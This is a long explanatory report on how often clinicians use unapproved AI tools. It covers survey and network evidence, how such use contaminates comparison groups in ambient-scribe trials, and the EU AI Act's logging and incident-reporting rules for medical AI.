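In the Wolters Kluwer survey, about 40% of both providers and administrators knew of a colleague who had used an unapproved AI tool, but only 17% admitted using one. A 2023 survey of 938 British public sector workers, about a quarter of them in the NHS, found a similar gap for generative AI of any kind, with 45% knowing of colleagues who used it and 22% using it themselves (cited in Blease et al., 2025).

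It is tempting to treat the larger number as the honest one, but a gap would appear even if everyone told the truth, because one user can have many colleagues. If a share *p* of staff use unapproved AI, each person works closely with *k* others, and there is a chance *v* that a given user's habit becomes known to a given colleague, then the share who know of at least one user is:

share who know a user = 1 − (1 − *p* × *v*)^*k*

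If each employee has ten close colleagues and nobody hides their use (*v* = 1), only 5% of staff would have to use unapproved AI for 40% to know a user. If 17% use it, the same result implies that a given colleague finds out roughly 30% of the time, and if 50% use it, only 10% of the time. The 40% figure is therefore compatible with anything from rare, open use to common, secret use. The formula also assumes that users are spread evenly. If they cluster in a few departments, fewer people will know one.

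The gap alone doesn't show that people lied about their own use. Better evidence comes from studies designed to test whether they do.

### Experiments on under-reporting

Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a computing conference in 2026. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Imas explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that students typically said others used AI four or five days a week, while their most common answer for themselves was zero to one day.

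The reasoning is that students answer questions about their peers more candidly than questions about themselves. According to the University of Chicago, the two percentages should roughly match because the respondents come from the same population as their peers. The researchers then asked other undergraduates to explain the gap, and many cited shame and fear of seeming incompetent.

But students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report compares this with research on alcohol, in which students often think others drink more heavily than they do. One respondent suggested that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to assume most students used AI.

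The wording might also explain part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that "the average student" uses AI, which is different from estimating that 90% of students use it. If every student correctly believed that 60% of the campus used AI, all of them could truthfully say that the average student was a user. The study is good evidence that students find AI use embarrassing, but the 30-point gap does not reliably measure how many hid it.

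A list experiment avoids questions about peers. Half of the participants see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used a chatbot to cheat". Nobody reveals which statements apply, so nobody has to confess. The researchers then calculate:

share who did it = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

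If the averages are 2.3 and 2.0, the difference of 0.3 gives an estimate of 30%. Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*. They estimated that the share who cheated with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

Tripling the Wolters Kluwer figure would give 51%, but there is little reason to think the same multiplier applies. Cheating is more shameful than using a chatbot to simplify a patient letter, though a doctor may have more to lose. A hospital could run its own list experiment, but it would need many participants. If the counts had a typical standard deviation of one, dividing 518 people into two groups would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 6,000 people.

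Clinicians have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. *Doctors using AI for clinical decision-making viewed negatively by peers, study finds* (Anderson, 2025) reports that in a Johns Hopkins experiment with 276 clinicians, participants took a more negative view of colleagues who used generative AI for decisions about patients. Bagla et al. add that participants rated these colleagues as less competent, and that describing the AI as a way to verify decisions only partly removed the effect. The experiment didn't measure concealment, but doctors who expect this reaction may well leave ChatGPT out of their survey answers.

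Medical publishing provides evidence of how often authors disclose AI use when the rules require it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* covers 7,251 articles from January 2022 to March 2025 in *JAMA Network Open*, a journal with a policy on disclosing AI use. The detector flagged 195 articles as containing AI-generated text, and only six of those (3.1%) disclosed using a language model for writing. Of all 7,251 articles, 15 disclosed this.

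Some of the 195 flagged articles were probably false alarms, since the detector was already flagging between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month before ChatGPT was available. A false-alarm rate of 1% throughout would account for about 73 of the 195, but the six disclosures would still cover only 5% of the rest. By March 2025 the detector was flagging 11.3% of articles, far more than false alarms at that rate could explain.

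Not all missing disclosures are deliberate. The researchers searched the acknowledgments for names such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they could have missed a disclosure that mentioned only "an AI tool". Other authors may have thought they did not need to disclose using AI to polish a paragraph. A hospital that relies on clinicians to declare AI use should expect the same problem, because an innocent omission leaves the same gap in the record as a deliberate one.

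### From users to uses

Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would not supply the denominator for a harm rate, because the share of people who have ever used a tool is a poor guide to how many times they used it.

In the hospital that Bagla and colleagues studied, 36 of the 54 clinicians who replied (67%) used AI for clinical work. Another 16 did not reply, so the share among all 70 was between 51% (if none of the 16 used AI) and 74% (if all did). Most users said they used AI less than 25% of the time for each of five tasks, such as listing possible diagnoses or choosing a test. The question was unclear about whether that meant 25% of all patients or only of those for whom the task arose. Someone who used AI for several tasks could also have used it with more than a quarter of patients.

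If 100 doctors each see 2,000 patients a year, and 17% of the doctors use unapproved AI with 5% of their patients, AI contributes to 1,700 of the 200,000 visits. If 67% use it with 25% of their patients, it contributes to 33,500 visits, about 20 times as many. A hospital that learned of ten harms from unapproved AI could therefore calculate a harm rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.6% of the visits involving it.

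*Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS* treats the share of GPs who use AI as the share of appointments that involve it. To estimate the carbon emissions from free chatbots in general practice, the paper takes the 2024 finding that 20% of GPs used generative AI and describes it as 20% of practices. It then assumes that 20% of Britain's roughly 403 million yearly GP appointments, or about 81 million, involve an unprocured tool. If the GPs who used AI did so in one appointment out of 20, the number would be about 4 million. The paper acknowledges that exact use in the NHS is unknown, but it gives its final estimate to the gram, at 348,555.790 kg of carbon.

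### What the network shows

Network data come from observed activity, so they don't depend on people's honesty or memory. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling cloud services, publishes figures from its health care customers. According to TechTarget's *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise*, use of personal AI applications fell from 82% to 32% in a year, while use of tools managed by the organisation rose from 12% to 56%. The share of users switching between the two rose from 5% to 10%.

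IT Brief New Zealand reports another set of Netskope figures, in which 43% of health care workers still use personal AI accounts at work, and the share using managed tools rose from 18% to 67% over 13 months. The two sets look inconsistent, but they probably differ only in how they count people who use both. The first set adds up to 99% in the earlier year and 98% in the later one, as it would if everyone belonged to a single group:

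| Share of AI users | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tools only | 82% | 32% |
| Managed tools only | 12% | 56% |
| Both | 5% | 10% |
| Any personal tool (calculated) | 87% | 42% |
| Any managed tool (calculated) | 17% | 66% |

The calculated totals for the later year, 42% and 66%, are within a point of the second set. These matches suggest, but do not prove, that the percentages describe only health workers who use AI. If so, a headline saying that 43% of health workers use personal AI accounts would give too high a figure, because it would ignore those who do not use AI.

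An earlier Netskope report, from 2025, found that more than two-thirds of health care's AI users sent sensitive data to personal accounts at work, according to DIGIT. The falling share of AI users with personal accounts is encouraging, and plausibly many people switched once their employer offered a good tool. But it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people use personal accounts. If a hospital had 1,000 AI users and 87% used personal accounts, that was 870 people. If the number of AI users then doubled, as it did among British GPs, and the share fell to 42%, 840 people would still use personal accounts.

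Some of the fall could also be use that monitoring no longer detects. A company monitoring work devices and networks cannot observe a doctor who opens ChatGPT on a private phone over a mobile connection. Netskope's customers block some AI applications, which gives staff a reason to use their phones instead. Such monitoring would also miss much of the use that the Swedish doctors described. The customers may not be typical either, since they have already bought software to control this problem.

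Netskope can sort the traffic it observes more easily by account than by purpose. An employee who uses a personal account to plan a staff party is counted the same way as one who uses one to ask about a patient's chest pain. The figures for applications are even coarser. Netskope (2026) found ChatGPT in use at 68% of health care organisations, but one employee may be enough for an organisation to count. Regulated data, such as patient records, accounted for 89% of data policy violations in health care, compared with 31% across industries. These are shares of violations, not of AI use, and hospitals hold more regulated data than most employers.

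Interviews suggest that approved tools reduce unapproved use without ending it. Leaders at the Australian infrastructure companies that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied said shadow AI had continued after their organisations introduced official tools, and one estimated use at "close to 80 or 90% of people". That figure is a guess from outside health care, but it is useful to compare with a dashboard because these managers knew of use that their monitoring did not capture.

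### Searching computers for AI agents

Software on the computer itself can find some things that network monitoring misses. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a controlled test of a free program that searches Windows computers for unapproved AI agents, which can open files and run commands with the user's permissions.

Agents are hard to recognise by behaviour alone, because an ordinary program may also connect to a remote service and run commands, for instance when it installs an update. The researchers call a program that behaves just like an agent but connects to a non-AI service the agent's "behavioural twin". To distinguish the two, their detector checks which service a program connects to and combines this with evidence from the computer's settings, installed software and history.

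They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The new detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds, so an organisation could run one every hour without noticeably slowing its computers.

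These results are promising, but they don't show how accurate detection would be in a hospital. The researchers built the agents themselves and warn that the test is too small to rank detectors. As with detectors of AI-written notes, a false-alarm rate too low to show up in nine workloads could still produce many wrong flags across 5,000 computers.

The detector also misses some kinds of agent, and it is better at finding software that runs continuously. It detected an intermittently active agent in about a third of scans. With eight hourly scans in a working day, it would have a 96% chance of detecting that agent at least once, if the scans were independent. It is therefore much more useful for counting computers with agents than for counting what the agents did. It does not read the content of users' work, which protects patients' privacy but prevents it from distinguishing a clinical task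 from a spreadsheet.

Clinicians in the health surveys mainly described using chatbots, medical search tools and scribes, which they can use in a browser or on a phone without installing an agent on a work computer. A hospital that found no agents could still have hundreds of doctors using ChatGPT. Detecting agents will matter more as they spread, but monitoring that can count users may not be able to repair the oversight record.

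### A plausible range

The Wolters Kluwer figure of 17% is a reasonable low estimate of the share of health workers who have used an unapproved AI tool, because the respondents knew the tool was unapproved and admitted using it. The 67% that Bagla and colleagues found is a reasonable high estimate. It comes from a single hospital that had endorsed no AI, and it counts any clinical use.

Network data point to a figure between them. If 52% to 67% of clinicians use AI, and 42% of AI users have a personal account that shows up on a work network, 22% to 28% of clinicians use personal accounts at work. This calculation combines British GPs, American hospital clinicians and the customers of a security company, so it is only a rough check. It also leaves out private phones, and including them would raise the figure.

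The evidence supports a range of about one in six to two in three clinicians using unapproved AI tools. Between a quarter and a half seems most likely where the employer has no popular approved tool, and a hospital with a good approved tool could be well below that. The range for the number of uses is much wider, because the most direct evidence is rough estimates from 36 clinicians at one American hospital.

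## Ambient scribe studies: when the comparison group has its own AI

Uncounted AI use can also distort post-deployment evaluations. Researchers usually judge an ambient scribe by comparing clinicians who have the hospital's scribe with clinicians who do not. If some clinicians in the second group draft their notes with ChatGPT or a free scribe on their phones, both groups include AI users. This problem is called contamination, and it occurs when people a study counts as not using a tool are using it or a similar one.

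### What the 2026 JAMA study measured

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) covers 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic centres. The centres introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, and 1,809 of the clinicians (21%) adopted one. For every eight hours of scheduled patient appointments, adoption was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes (about 3%) in the electronic health record and 16.0 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation. Adopters also saw about half a patient more per week. The time they spent in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

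The reductions are measured in minutes per eight hours of appointments, but some reports change or omit that unit. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the centres, calls them "daily", which is right only for a clinician with eight hours of appointments that day. HealthDay (2026) gives the minutes without saying what period they cover. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, reports them per encounter, which can't be right. Adopters had been spending about 161 minutes on documentation per eight hours of appointments, and saving 16 minutes per encounter would save a clinician who saw 11 patients in that time 176 minutes.

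The times came from Signal, a database of activity in Epic's record software. "Adoption" meant receiving access to a scribe, whether or not the clinician used it. At four of the five centres, clinicians opted in. Some scribe vendors could not supply data on use, so use is unknown for 452 adopters. Another 577 used their scribe for at least half of their visits, and they saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time, compared with 9.8 minutes for all other adopters. The paper gives the share of frequent users as about 32%, but this counts everyone with missing data as an infrequent user. Among adopters with known use, the share was 43%.

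The researchers compared the change in adopters' time with the change in non-adopters'. Before statistical adjustment, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes and non-adopters' rose by about seven. About half of the raw difference therefore came from the 6,772 non-adopters, so it matters whether they used other AI tools. The paper's main text does not report whether any of them did.

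### Two randomised trials

In a randomised trial, keen clinicians can't choose the scribe for themselves, but the comparison group can still find its own AI.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or usual care for two months from November 2024. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with usual care, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5%. The 1.7% reduction with DAX was not statistically significant. The abstract gives no figure for AI use in the usual-care group.

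*A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a preprint, describes recruiting doctors through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders. The usual-care group therefore consisted of about 80 doctors who had joined a scribe trial but had not received a scribe. They probably had more reason than most doctors to try one on their own.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get access to the scribe Abridge at week 1, 7 or 13. Those still waiting formed the comparison group. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that this design guaranteed access for everyone. Scaled to an eight-hour workday, time in notes fell by 21 minutes and work outside working hours fell by 30 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026).

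Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe was used for a median of 71% of notes. They found that scaling the log data had created some extreme values. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside working hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The reduction in time spent in notes persisted when they excluded the top 0.5%.

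This trial did record how clinicians wrote notes beforehand. The reported methods were typing, templates, dictation, scribes, a program called Fluency Direct and "other", which one person chose because a student helped. The list doesn't include chatbots, perhaps because nobody used one or because nobody thought to mention it. The answers also don't cover tools that clinicians started using while they waited.

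| Study | Comparison group | Use of the official scribe | Information on other AI in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians without access | At least half of visits for 577 adopters, less for 780, unknown for 452 | None in the main text |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (UCLA) | Usual care | 33.5% of visits (DAX), 29.5% (Nabla) | None in the abstract |
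| Afshar and Baumann (Wisconsin) | Clinicians waiting for access | Median of 71% of notes | Methods used before the trial, with no entry for chatbots |

A few smaller studies have partly dealt with the problem. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a Dutch study of GPs before and after they got a scribe, excluded anyone who had already used AI transcription during consultations. That rule would not exclude a GP who pasted rough notes into ChatGPT after the patient left. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, documentation took 72.6 seconds less per patient when doctors used the official scribe. The comparison group was all visits without the official scribe, so it would have included any visit where the doctor used a private one.

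Reporting rules may partly explain why researchers don't report whether the comparison group used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing frameworks for AI trials do not account for unsanctioned use of models, so researchers can follow the usual checklist and still leave this information out.

### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

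If the tools work equally well in both groups, the size of the bias is easy to calculate:

measured effect = true effect × (*s* − *c*)

Here *s* is the share of the scribe group that uses AI, *c* is the share of the comparison group that does, and the true effect is the average difference AI makes to someone who uses it.

In an invented example, AI saves each user 20 minutes a day. In the scribe group, 80% use it, so the group saves an average of 16 minutes. In the comparison group, 30% use private AI, which saves that group an average of six minutes. The study measures the difference:

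20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 minutes

The measured effect is ten minutes, half the true effect of twenty. Contamination accounts for only six minutes of the difference. The other four are lost because a fifth of the scribe group did not use the scribe.

The formula assumes that both tools work equally well, which matters a lot. If the private tool were a clumsy chatbot that saved only five minutes, the comparison group would save an average of 1.5 minutes and the study would measure a benefit of 14.5 minutes. If the private tool saved 40 minutes, the study would measure a benefit of only four minutes, and the hospital might conclude that AI barely helps even though its staff had found a better tool. The formula also assumes that AI helps its users equally in both groups.

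For a study of changes over time, like the one in *JAMA*, *s* and *c* are the changes in each group's AI use. Suppose adopters used private AI for 20% of their notes beforehand and the official scribe for 60% afterwards, while non-adopters' private use rose from 10% to 20%. AI use would have risen by 40 percentage points among adopters and 10 among non-adopters, so a tool that saved 20 minutes would appear to save six.

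The smaller number, ten minutes in the first example, is the right one for a hospital that wants to know how much time it would gain by buying a scribe, given what its staff already do. It would mislead a hospital that took it as the difference between working with AI and working without it.

Contamination hides harms in the same way, so AI can look safer as well as less useful than it is. Suppose 2% of notes written without AI contain a serious error, compared with 4% of notes written with it. If the scribe group uses AI for 80% of its notes and the comparison group uses it for 30%, serious errors would appear in 3.6% and 2.6% of their notes, respectively. AI would seem to add one serious error per 100 notes, when it actually adds two.

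Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, looked for contamination in an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and only some had an AI assistant built into the page. The researchers checked whether the others left the page and whether their word counts suddenly jumped. They suspected 13% of the comparison group of using AI, and estimated that AI use differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups.

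Those figures imply that about 83% of the AI group used the assistant. By the formula, contamination would have reduced the measured effect by about 16% (13 divided by 83). The participants were strangers doing a 20-minute task for a gift card, so we can't infer much about doctors from the contamination rate. But the experiment shows that contamination can occur even in a short study, and that researchers can look for it without relying on participants to admit it.

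### When the work moves to a browser

The measured benefit can also be too large, because the log misses work done outside the record system. If a doctor used to write notes in the record and now corrects an AI draft in a browser, the time spent in the browser looks like time saved.

Suppose a doctor spends 60 minutes a day writing notes in the record. With a scribe, the doctor spends 35 minutes in the record and 15 on the scribe's web page. The log shows a saving of 25 minutes, but the doctor has saved only 10.

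With some scribes, clinicians edit the AI's draft outside the health record. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a systematic review, describes a study in which clinicians recorded visits with Abridge's phone app and edited the drafts in a web editor. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians at the University of Chicago recorded patients on their own devices, then reviewed the AI's note and transferred it to the record. Their time in notes was 15.9% lower with the scribe, or about 1.8 minutes per appointment. If they spent one minute per appointment editing outside the record, more than half of that saving would disappear.

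*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that they spent "nontrivial time" curating the scribes' output for their record systems. The problem should be smaller where the scribe sends its draft straight into the record, as Wisconsin's did, because clinicians can edit it there.

Private AI moves work out of the record too. A doctor in the comparison group who writes a letter in ChatGPT and pastes it into the record will seem to have written it in seconds. If each AI user in either group moves the same amount of work, the log will show:

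measured saving = (true saving + time moved) × (*s* − *c*)

The same result can therefore come from very different tools. All four invented studies below would report a saving of ten minutes:

| True saving per user | Time moved to a browser | AI use in scribe group | AI use in comparison group | Saving in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0 | 80% | 30% | 10 minutes |
| 12.5 minutes | 0 | 80% | 0% | 10 minutes |
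| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% | 30% | 10 minutes |
| 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% | 0% | 10 minutes |

In the third study, the two biases cancel and the log gives the right answer by luck.

There is some evidence against a large shift of editing to the browser. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes of logged note time a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians surveyed in the study said they saved hours each week. If they had been spending much of the saved time editing in a browser, they would probably have reported a smaller saving than the log recorded. This evidence is weak, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the survey covered all the participants while the log analysis covered only frequent users.

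### METR's developers who would not work without AI

People can also distort an evaluation openly, by refusing to work without the tool. The best-documented case comes from software development. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explained in February why it no longer trusted the design of its experiment on AI and productivity.

Open-source developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

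METR believes these numbers probably understate how much AI was helping. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

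Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time for six of them by 10% and for the other four by 60%, an average of 30%. If the developer leaves those four out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%, even if everyone follows the rules and records their time accurately.

METR attributes the study's problems only partly to developers' preferences. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown.

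*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on an online forum, explored how much selection could matter. Using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, it calculated a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. Its author stresses that the 20% is not a best guess.

METR's experience shows that an experiment can become less informative as people come to like the tool it tests. It isn't evidence of secret AI use, since the developers were open about what they were doing. Scribe trials may have the same problem. The Wisconsin trial excluded clinicians who already had a scribe and would not give it up. In interviews afterwards, nearly all of the ten participants questioned said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the software. They would probably be hard to recruit for a new trial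 that required three months without it.

Self-selection can also inflate results. In the *JAMA* study, clinicians at four centres chose whether to adopt a scribe. Those who expected to save the most time were probably more likely to adopt one, so the average clinician might save less than the study found.

### How large the bias could be for scribes

The accounts of the scribe studies described here include no direct measurement of private AI use in the comparison group. It is well established that clinicians use unapproved AI and that contamination of a comparison group can shrink the measured effect. Such contamination has plausibly shrunk the effects measured in scribe trials, but this has not been shown.

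The size of the bias depends on how many notes people write with private AI, not on how many people use it. If 40% of a comparison group used private AI, but only for a tenth of their notes, *c* would be 4%. That would reduce the measured effect by about 13% in a trial with 30% uptake, like UCLA's, and by about 6% in one with 71% uptake, like Wisconsin's. If private AI helped write 20% of the comparison group's notes, the reductions would be about 67% and 28%. The same amount of contamination therefore biases the result much more when uptake of the official tool is low.

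Changes in the comparison groups' documentation time don't establish whether those doctors were using their own AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, as it would if some of them were using their own AI, but better templates or a software update could have had the same effect. In the *JAMA* study, non-adopters' documentation time rose, which is evidence against widespread, effective use of private AI, although their time might have risen further without such use.

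The smaller figures seem more realistic for these studies, which collected their data between 2023 and 2025, when most clinicians who used AI seem to have used it only occasionally. Contamination could be much worse in a trial that starts now, because British GPs, at least, use AI much more than they did in early 2025.

Human scribes can shrink the measured benefit in the same way. Before the Wisconsin trial, 12 of the 66 clinicians had used scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, cites a study of two emergency departments in which human scribes reduced documentation time by 36%. An AI scribe that replaces a human one may save the clinician no time but still save the hospital money. Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians using virtual scribes from 250 to 35 after expanding its use of an AI scribe, and reported saving $4.4 million.

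### Designs and questions that would measure it

The easiest improvement is to ask both groups about other AI tools, before the trial and several times during it. The question should be about notes rather than habits, such as "In your last clinic session, how many notes did you write with help from any AI tool other than the study's scribe, including tools on your own phone?"

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 doctors working on clinical cases, comes close to measuring contamination. The researchers counted messages to the study's AI assistant and asked the doctors after each task what resources they had used. But their analysis by actual use still counted every response from the conventional group as no-AI. A trial measuring contamination would need to classify those responses by actual use too.

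If people answer honestly, researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups. In the first example, 10 / (0.8 − 0.3) gives the true effect of 20 minutes. If only half of the private users admit it, *c* will seem to be 15% and the corrected effect will be 15.4 minutes, which is still closer to the true effect than the measured 10. Anonymous answers would help, and so would a promise that managers will not see them.

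Researchers can also check the answers against the log, using a version of the method that Cruces and colleagues used. They would look for long passages that appear in a note all at once and do not come from a template or an earlier note. Some of these passages will come from a dictation program or a colleague's email, so the method would work better for comparing groups than for accusing individuals.

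Detecting work that has moved to a browser requires timing it. A hospital could ask the scribe's vendor for the time clinicians spend editing drafts and add it to the time in the record. This would miss private tools, but an observer would catch many of them. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a study in Singapore in which observers watched nine clinicians in 78 consultations with a scribe and 91 without. Researchers running a large trial could observe a similar number of consultations and use them to correct their log data.

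METR is considering several changes to its design, and each has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would cost more per hour. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would stop people from holding back the ones AI is best at, but the tasks might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but would deter more of the developers who dislike working without it.

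The most informative design for scribe studies would probably have three groups. One would get the official scribe, another would work as usual and report any private AI use, and a third would agree to use no AI for a few observed clinic sessions. In the 20-minute example, the usual-care group would save six minutes compared with the third group, and the scribe group would save 16. The hospital would then know how much time AI was already saving its staff, and that buying the scribe would save another ten minutes. Limiting the AI-free period to a few sessions should make it easier to recruit clinicians who would refuse to give up AI for months.

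## Logging laws and attempted repairs

Researchers can design a trial to detect private AI use, but regulators usually have to rely on the logs and incident reports that companies and hospitals produce. Some laws therefore require these organizations to produce more of these records. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

Most of the Act's record-keeping duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Or its intended use, such as triage of emergency patients, can be listed in Annex III. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually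 the company that develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, the person or organisation that uses it professionally.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for medical tools, so a medical tool could plausibly comply without recording which doctor checked its output.

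The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers have the same duty under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months is probably long enough if a faulty summary harms a patient within weeks, but it is too short if a missed tumour comes to light two years later. However, the Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which could mean keeping logs for longer.

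Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider must, where relevant, analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. In principle, that could cover a doctor who pastes an AI scribe's draft into a chatbot to shorten it, but neither the scribe's provider nor the chatbot's would normally know that the doctor had done this.

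Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

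The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim of incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. But the reporting deadlines begin only when somebody becomes aware of an incident. No deadline begins if a chatbot's summary leaves out why a colleague stopped a drug and everyone takes the resulting injury for an ordinary medication error.

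### What the 2026 amendments postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's logging duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I, including medical devices.

The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it is unclear what, if anything, a company has to report now. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports and several countries had not appointed all the authorities they need. The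 Commission's guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 is due by 2 September 2027.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used by public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The rules for medical AI could change again. The amendments let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 12, where device law already provides equivalent protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a separate proposal to revise device law would make that law the primary framework for medical AI.

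### A doctor pastes a case into a chatbot

Suppose a hospital doctor in Austria is puzzled by a patient's fever and rash. The doctor copies the history and blood results into a general chatbot, using a personal account, and asks for likely diagnoses. The chatbot does not mention a drug reaction. The doctor continues the drug that is causing the rash, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Assume that all the postponed rules already apply.

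Most of the duties depend on what the provider intended the chatbot for. If its instructions, marketing and terms of service consistently exclude medical use, the chatbot is probably not high-risk, and Articles 12, 26, 72 and 73 do not apply. The Commission's draft guidelines make that exclusion hard to claim. If a provider presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything, the guidelines treat high-risk uses as intended too, and excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

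The draft is not binding, though. Annex III covers deciding which emergency patient to treat first, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), but not suggesting a diagnosis on a ward. The chatbot used for the patient with the rash would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device, which again depends on what its provider intended.

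It is also unclear who the deployer is. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, but the doctor is using the chatbot at work. The hospital never authorised it and may have banned it, so the deployer could be the doctor alone. In that case, the duty to keep logs might only require the doctor not to delete the conversation.

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital might do this by telling its staff to triage patients with a general chatbot. It is uncertain whether one doctor asking the chatbot a question would count, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

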